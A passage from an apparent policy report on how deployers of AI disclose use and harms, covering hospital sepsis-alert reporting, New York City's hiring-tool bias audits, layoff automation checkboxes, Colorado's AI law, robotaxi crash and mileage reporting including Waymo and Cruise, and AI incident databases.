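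The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a single system that also covers drugs and vaccines. The change should make the reports easier to search, but it will not by itself add facts missing from them.

### Confidential reporting and the 2025 guidance

Hospitals can also report to a patient safety organisation, which collects accounts of errors and near misses from healthcare providers and looks for common causes. A 2005 federal law makes material prepared for these organisations confidential and generally keeps it out of court. Staff can therefore describe a mistake more openly than they might in public, but patients and outside researchers learn much less. The law does not protect ordinary medical records or excuse hospitals from mandatory reports to the FDA.

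In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, recommended this route for AI in guidance they called initial and high-level. The guidance encourages hospitals to report near misses, unsafe recommendations and poor performance without identifying patients, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals can report through patient safety organisations, the Joint Commission's existing process for serious events, or a CHAI registry that combines anonymous reports.

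Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product and whether it can be tested locally, and to put someone in charge of monitoring it. The guidance is voluntary and does not create a public count of incidents or overrides.

The Joint Commission followed up in June 2026 with a certificate, also voluntary, for hospitals that use AI responsibly (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). At about the same time, CHAI published detailed advice on putting the guidance into practice. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the certificate assesses how a hospital manages AI and does not evaluate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a sepsis model that misses most cases.

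### Small hospitals and lawsuits

Reporting would be hardest for small hospitals, which have fewer specialists and already do less testing. Their results would also be less reliable because they have fewer patients. Suppose a small hospital treats 3,000 patients in a year, 54 of whom develop sepsis, and its model detects 60% of those cases. The model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 72%, so the hospital could not rule out that it misses more than half of all cases.

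Shared testing would help with both problems. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers compared the results without moving any patient data. Small hospitals could do the same through a network, a university or their record supplier, which could write the analysis once for everyone. The results should come from similar hospitals, because an average of very different sites would hide the kind of variation that the four systems found. (Pooling is even more useful for rare injuries, which one hospital may never see twice.)

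The fear of lawsuits is reasonable too. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the FDA's new system will help experts working for people who sue device makers. A hospital might worry that publishing a high error rate would invite claims against it.

But hospitals already have some protection. Federal law generally prevents people from using a hospital's own device report as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew that the report was false. Patient safety organisations offer similar protection for more detailed accounts. An injured patient can still sue using medical records and witnesses.

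Confidentiality is easier to justify for a nurse's account of a mistake than for a hospital's yearly totals. The account may identify a patient or a colleague, and staff may not write it honestly if a lawyer could read it. The number of alerts, the override rate and the share of sampled alerts that were correct pose much less risk to individuals. A reasonable compromise would be for hospitals to publish those figures, combined with those of similar hospitals where the numbers are small, and send the detailed accounts to a patient safety organisation.

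## Employers: hiring audits and layoff notices

New York City asks employers how often a hiring tool lets through people of each sex and race. It asks for this simpler figure because employers, unlike hospitals using sepsis alerts, cannot check a tool's rejections against later results. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring software. New York State has since begun asking employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff.

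### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion into jobs based in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. Software that only transcribes an interview is not covered.

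The employer's use of the output matters too. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool falls under the law only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

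The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a ranking 40% of the weight and an interview 45%, but it does cover a competitor that uses the same software with those weights reversed. Applicants cannot see the weights, so each employer in effect decides whether the law applies to it, much as US federal agencies do with the "principal basis" test.

### The bias audit

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit normally uses records of real applicants. Employers can pool their records, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own records.

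The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who moved forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. The table shows three of the groups in the department's example.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
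| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Black applicants in this example were 84% as likely to advance as white applicants. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In the department's second example, 64.2% of Hispanic applicants scored above the median for "culture fit", compared with 37.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.58.

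Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using that tool as long as it published the result. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate.

The auditor also has to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, where the numbers can be very small. In the first example, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish that group's size and selection rate.

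An impact ratio does not show whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which applicants are suing Workday.

### What employers must post

The employer has to post a summary in the jobs section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, and the source of the data. It also gives each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

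Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. They can do this on their website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer does not have to offer one.

Few other disclosure rules require a deployer to publish the number of people its system assessed. But a pooled audit gives only the combined total, not the number of applicants each employer screened. The summary also has no count of overrides, and overrides can distort the ratio. If the audit counts who got an interview after the employer used the tool, a recruiter who interviews many women the tool ranked low will make the tool look fairer than it is.

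### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

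Only 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the researchers could not tell whether any of the others had broken the law. An employer might have posted nothing because it had no such tool, had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or was still looking for an auditor. It might not have known about the law, or might have kept its audit private. It might also have emailed its notices, or posted its documents where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

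The missing figure is the number of employers that the law covered. If 20 of the 391 used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied. If 200 did, the rate would be 9%. (Even the 18 may include employers that the law did not cover, since one report came with a disclaimer that the tool fell outside the definition.)

The researchers also contacted employers to ask what they had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. A count of published audits would not show that the law had changed this employer's behaviour.

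The audits that employers did publish were reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began, and the researchers could not establish why.

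Employers have a financial reason to keep poor results private. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. As a result, the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### The comptroller's audit

City officials did little to find out what the silent employers were doing. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

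The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached it.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* predicted more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, under a new commissioner with more money and staff. For hiring tools, the extra staff will make little difference if they review only the audits that companies choose to publish.

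### New York's layoff notices

New York State asks employers for much less. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires them to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer answers yes by ticking a box and then names the technology, according to the National Law Review.

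In almost a year, New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None of the employers gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs or employers are not reporting the reason accurately.

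If every employer answered truthfully, a result of zero out of 162 would suggest that automation contributed to layoffs at no more than about 2% of such employers. That is possible, particularly because the form doesn't cover many of the ways a company can shrink. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, employers with at least 50 full-time employees have to file if they lay off 250 people, or 25 who make up at least a third of the staff at one site. A company that replaced 20 translators with software, or stopped hiring new ones, would not have to file.

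But employers do cite AI elsewhere. According to Giella, the job-cuts tracking firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The comparison with New York is imperfect because most of the state's notices came before this rise, and a few very large companies could account for many of the jobs. Some companies may also cite AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Even so, it would be surprising if none of the 162 employers had anything to report.

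Employers can easily avoid saying yes on the form. An empty box could mean that automation played no part, that the employer was unsure, or that someone skipped the question. A company that buys an AI system in January and cuts staff in June can also tell itself that the reason was cost. Ticking the box brings no benefit and may bring bad publicity. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The zero is therefore weak evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs in New York.

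Other states are adopting similar questions. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. From July 2027, California will require a disclosure if AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. "Causes" is a stricter test than "contributed", so employers may find it even easier to conclude that they have nothing to disclose.

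In June 2026, New York's legislature approved a bill that would require yearly reports on how AI affects hiring and business practices. The requirement would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). After the vote, the bill's sponsors urged the governor to sign it.

### The federal job-impact bill

The proposed AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would collect more than a tick in a box. Large companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the combined results. MeriTalk lists four things they would report:

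- layoffs due to AI
- positions left unfilled because of AI
- hiring driven by AI
- retraining because of AI

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

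Counting unfilled positions would help, because a company can replace people with software without laying anyone off. Counting new jobs would make the figures less one-sided. Requiring a number every quarter would also make it harder for companies to leave the question blank. But companies would still decide for themselves which changes were due to AI, so two that made the same cuts could report very different numbers.

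### Colorado's abandoned duty to report discrimination

Colorado came closer than New York to making employers report harm. Its 2024 AI act would have required organisations that used AI in important decisions, including hiring, to publish a statement about the kinds of high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. An organisation that found that one of these systems had caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

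The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement, according to Alston & Bird. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the replacement's start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. As of December 2026, neither law applies to deployers in Colorado.

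The new law drops the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and focuses on informing the people affected. According to DLA Piper (2026), a deployer must tell them before using an automated system and explain any decision that goes against them. A rejected applicant may learn more from this explanation than from a public statement. But the attorney general will no longer receive reports that could show the same system causing discrimination at several employers.

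The abandoned duty required deployers to report only the discrimination they discovered, so an employer that never compared selection rates might have had nothing to report. The 2024 act also required yearly reviews for discrimination, which would have made it harder for employers to say they hadn't discovered any.

The new law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, so employers will again have to judge whether it covers them. The state's draft rules of October 2026 set out when a system is presumed to have that influence. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption. He also asked for businesses to have at least a year to comply, because the attorney general's offer to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not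 bind future decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations called for stronger rules. A broad presumption would be useful because an employer would need a reason to treat its tool as exempt.

### What silence can reveal

The absence of an audit is informative only if most of the employers that should publish one do. Suppose that 60 of 100 employers use a covered hiring tool and that five of the 60 publish an audit. Of the 95 that publish nothing, 55 use a tool, or 58%. Finding no audit therefore lowers an applicant's estimate of the chance that an employer uses a covered tool only from 60% to 58%.

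If 54 of the 60 employers using a tool published their audits, only six of the 46 that published nothing would be using one, or 13%. The applicant could then be fairly confident that no covered tool had ranked her. She cannot be that confident under New York's law, because nobody knows how many employers it covers. A blank box on the state's layoff form likewise means little unless employers usually tick it when automation played a part.

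### Declarations and random audits

Wright and colleagues would take most of the discretion away from employers. They suggest that the law could cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer gives it. They also favour audits in a consistent format, published in one place. Some employers would have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions, but there would be no more arguments about how much weight a tool carries. If an employer had no published audit, the public still couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law or not using a tool.

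A mandatory declaration would help separate those cases. Each year, every employer above a certain size would state whether it used no automated hiring tool, one it considered exempt, or a covered one for which it had published the audit. An employer claiming an exemption would have to name the tool and give its reason. The 23 employers that told the researchers the law did not apply to them would have had to explain why.

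New York's layoff form shows that employers may give the convenient answer. But it is easier to check whether an employer uses a tool than why it laid people off. A regulator could compare the declarations with vendors' customer lists, like the one the court ordered Workday to produce, although a city may have no power to demand such a list from a vendor based elsewhere. Some employers would make false declarations because they did not know their recruitment software included AI.

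Random audits could provide the missing count of employers that use covered tools. If inspectors examined 100 randomly chosen employers that had published nothing and found covered tools at 30 of them, the true share among all such employers would probably be between 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to estimate how many employers were breaking the law. But the inspectors would need the power to demand records, and Wright and colleagues note that Local Law 144 does not give the city's department proactive investigatory powers. The inspectors would also have to recognise violations more reliably than the department did in its 32 reviews.

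Random audits would be less effective as a deterrent. With a 1% chance of inspection each year and a maximum fine of $547,500, an employer could expect to pay about $5,500 a year. It might accept that cost to keep a bad audit out of court. Inspectors could catch more violations by also targeting employers whose declarations conflict with vendors' records. They would have to keep those results separate from the random sample, which would otherwise overstate how common violations are.

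Employers would still have a reason to hide poor results. Goldfarb suggests giving credit to those that commission independent audits and fix the problems they find. Complete immunity would be unfair to applicants who had already missed out on a job, but a regulator could give employers a short period to correct a newly discovered problem before penalising them.

Layoff notice forms could require employers to answer yes or no to whether they had introduced software in the past year that performed any of the departing workers' tasks, instead of asking what caused the layoff. A yes would not prove that the software caused it, but the workers would often know whether the answer was true, so the state could check the answers by asking a random sample of them.

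## Driverless car operators: miles, disengagements and crashes

Waymo builds the software that drives its cars and runs the taxi service that uses them, so it is both a developer and a deployer. Companies like Waymo have to report crashes to regulators, and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Few other deployers report both how much they use an AI system and what goes wrong with it.

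### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued the order in June 2021. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA had few timely crash notices before then, and they were inconsistent across companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

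The order lists the companies that have to report, including carmakers, software suppliers and operators. Operators run cars with an automated driving system, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. The order also covers driver assistance, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers and brakes while a person stays alert. If several companies are responsible for the same car, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

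A company has to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, even if the software handed control back to a person just before the impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Within five days | Within five days |
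| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The rules were stricter in 2021, when companies had to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the second change, arguing that the government should be strengthening the programme. Because of the new threshold, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 would not necessarily mean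 the cars had become safer.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend and modify its collection of the reports, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential. California's rules now ensure that companies will still have to send the state the same crash data if the federal government drops the requirement.

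The order does not ask companies how many miles their cars drive. Companies reported 927 crashes in about a year, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but without mileage that total cannot show whether driverless cars crash often or rarely. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash, so the number of reports can exceed the number of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024.

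### Why California dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when a person or the system ends automated driving. Under rules from 2018, companies testing cars in California had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of their automated miles and disengagements. The DMV abolished the disengagement reports in rules adopted on 28 April 2026, but kept the requirement to report miles and extended it to cars in commercial service.

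The old rules defined a disengagement as a deactivation that happened because the technology failed or safety required someone to take over. Yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If a test driver took over near a school as a precaution, one company might therefore have counted it as a disengagement while another did not.

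The figure also depended on where a company drove and how careful its test drivers were. Suppose two companies with equally good software each drive 100,000 miles. One tests on quiet suburban streets and meets 20 difficult situations, while the other tests in a city centre and meets 200. If their drivers take over in half of these situations, the suburban company has one disengagement per 10,000 miles and the city company has one per 1,000, a tenfold difference caused only by where they drove.

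Now suppose the city company tells its drivers to take over in every difficult situation. Its testing becomes safer, but its disengagement rate doubles to one per 500 miles. It could lower the rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make a crash more likely.

The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Waymo, the only robotaxi company with such a permit, was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

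California DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding them and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the DMV's reasoning is sound. In their place, companies have to report:

- miles driven
- immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it
- system failures that lead a test driver to take over
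- hard braking, for cars on a testing permit only

Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others are being phased in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) says the state's Public Utilities Commission has not changed its separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

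Hard braking is defined so that a computer can identify it. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Cars will still brake hard more often on city streets than on empty roads, and braking hard to avoid a child is the right decision. Companies therefore also have to report what kind of object the car was reacting to.

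The immobilisation reports fill a larger gap, because the DMV had known about stranded cars only from news reports and social media, and San Francisco's transport authority had relied partly on emergency calls. Companies must now report how long a car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. In December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

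Companies still have to use judgement when deciding what to report as a system failure. If the software misreads a junction and the test driver prevents a crash, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned or merely made a poor choice. California could stop receiving reports of some of the most useful disengagements along with the trivial ones.

Override counts in other fields have the same weaknesses. An employer that asks recruiters to reread every rejected application will report more overrides than one that tells them to trust the ranking, even if both use the same tool. Clinicians' overrides also depend on how difficult their patients are and what the hospital tells them to do. A regulator that ranked organisations by override rate would reward those that discouraged staff from intervening. It would learn more by following one organisation over time, provided the organisation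 kept the same definition of an override and the same instructions to staff, and recorded whether each override corrected an error or was only a precaution.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which works out to about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

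Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that counts its own cars this way has to count human drivers the same way, or its cars will look worse than they are.

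Finally, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to a still large 74% or so.

Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash descriptions in the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they analysed met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. The table compares the two analyses.

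| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted towards Waymo's streets | Wider urban areas |
| Unreported human crashes | Added by estimate | Not added |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
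| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Because the two analyses agree closely, it is hard to attribute Waymo's result to a favourable choice of method. But both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so they are not independent. Insurance claims provide a partial check, since people outside Waymo file them. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo covered about 25 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

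Results for single cities depend much more on the method. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their comparison area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, where driving may be easier than on the streets Waymo uses. When they counted all crashes that people would report, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on very few crashes.

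### What the comparison leaves out

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Teoh and colleagues give this as one reason for the low injury rate, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which an air bag went off also fell by 82%. Air bags work whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

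Injury data were also missing for seven of the 64 crashes. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be about 72% below the human rate.

Waymo improved least on rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another driver hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice. California's hard-braking reports could help show whether sudden stops contribute, but they don't cover cars in commercial service.

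The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car allegedly contributed. If a cyclist swerved around a stopped Waymo car and hit a van, the crash would not count. Waymo excludes these cases because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some of the harm that driverless cars may cause.

Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, people driving the same distance would have had about six fatal crashes, so even a total of two could be due to chance. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the rarity of catastrophic crashes and to Waymo's use of roads it has already mapped.

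Having a lower crash rate than the average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, but it does not show how many of Waymo's remaining crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

An operator that analyses its own safety chooses which results to emphasise. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its mileage, a list of the crashes it counted and the identifiers needed to find them in the federal data. Outsiders can repeat the calculation but cannot check the mileage or read the full crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions had some text removed, and that companies had blanked out a few entirely.

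Most other operators disclose much less. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate their crash rates because they do not publish their driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash and stop companies from removing the entire description of a crash. Without these changes, researchers will have to keep reading the reports one by one as fleets grow.

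### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

According to the California State Assembly, Cruise then faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. The rest of the recording mattered because another driver had caused the first impact, but Cruise's software had set the car moving again. Without that part, the crash looked like one that Cruise could hardly have prevented.

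The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, and Cruise never got them back. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement, over the company's failure to report the crash fully. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, and the service never resumed. Under the current federal order, a late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

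A crash count would not have exposed the omission, because Cruise could have reported one crash and one injured pedestrian without mentioning the dragging. The dragging belonged in the written description, which companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The only other fields they can ask it to withhold are the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Regulators therefore need to see the original recording of a serious crash, from before the impact until the car's final stop. California's new rules let the DMV demand specific information about an incident, but the DMV still has to know what to ask for.

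### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol operation that was holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

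Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where the service was available, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to fix the problem.

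Waymo's figure of 82% comes from a comparison that leaves out freeways, so the restriction does not contradict it. Crash reports would not reveal this kind of problem either, because the federal order defines a crash as a physical impact. If a car drives past road workers without touching anyone or anything, the operator has no crash to report. Such near misses could become more serious as the fleet grows, because cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake.

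California's new reports could also miss a taxi that enters a closure and drives out again, because it would not count as immobilised and would have no test driver to report a system failure. Since January 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car appear to break a traffic law, but this does not cover incidents that no officer sees. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

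The DMV's new rules at least let it respond more proportionately. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In Waymo's case, it could bar the company's cars from freeways and leave the city service running.

The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The number of times Waymo's cars enter closed roads per freeway mile would help the DMV decide. There is probably no human rate to compare this with, since few drivers report such mistakes, but the DMV could compare Waymo's rate before and after each software change to see whether the recall had reduced the problem.

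## What AI incident databases learn without deployers' reports

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, but most organisations that use AI have no similar duty. The public record of what goes wrong with their systems comes mainly from journalists, courts and volunteers, whose accounts end up in AI incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three of these databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

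### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, relies on contributors to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident, adds to an existing entry or does not belong in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching systematically for incidents.

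*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors test this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024 (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024), and its entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

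The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. The monitor counts an event as an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. A near miss is therefore an incident in the AIID but a hazard in the OECD's monitor. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

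The third project is the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, its agreement with the AIID does not independently confirm a trend.

The AIID has separate fields for the developer and the deployer, but its deployers include anyone who intentionally used the system, even a scammer who clones a voice. A count of them would mix hospitals and employers with criminals. Allmendinger and colleagues point out an entry that lists hackers as deployers alongside the social media company whose AI system they exploited. The OECD's description of its fields mentions the industry and the people affected, but not the developer or deployer. The MIT tracker's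 view of each incident has included a list of "alleged entities".

Allmendinger and colleagues therefore had to work out the roles again from the source articles, using two language models. The models' answers agreed less on who had deployed a system (0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on who had provided it (0.86 to 0.92). A news story about a chatbot usually names the company that provided it, but may be vague about which organisation deployed it.

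### One court filing

In April 2026 a large law firm filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy case. The incident became entry 1558 in the AI Incident Database, and Atherton and McGregor use it to show editors how to build a record.

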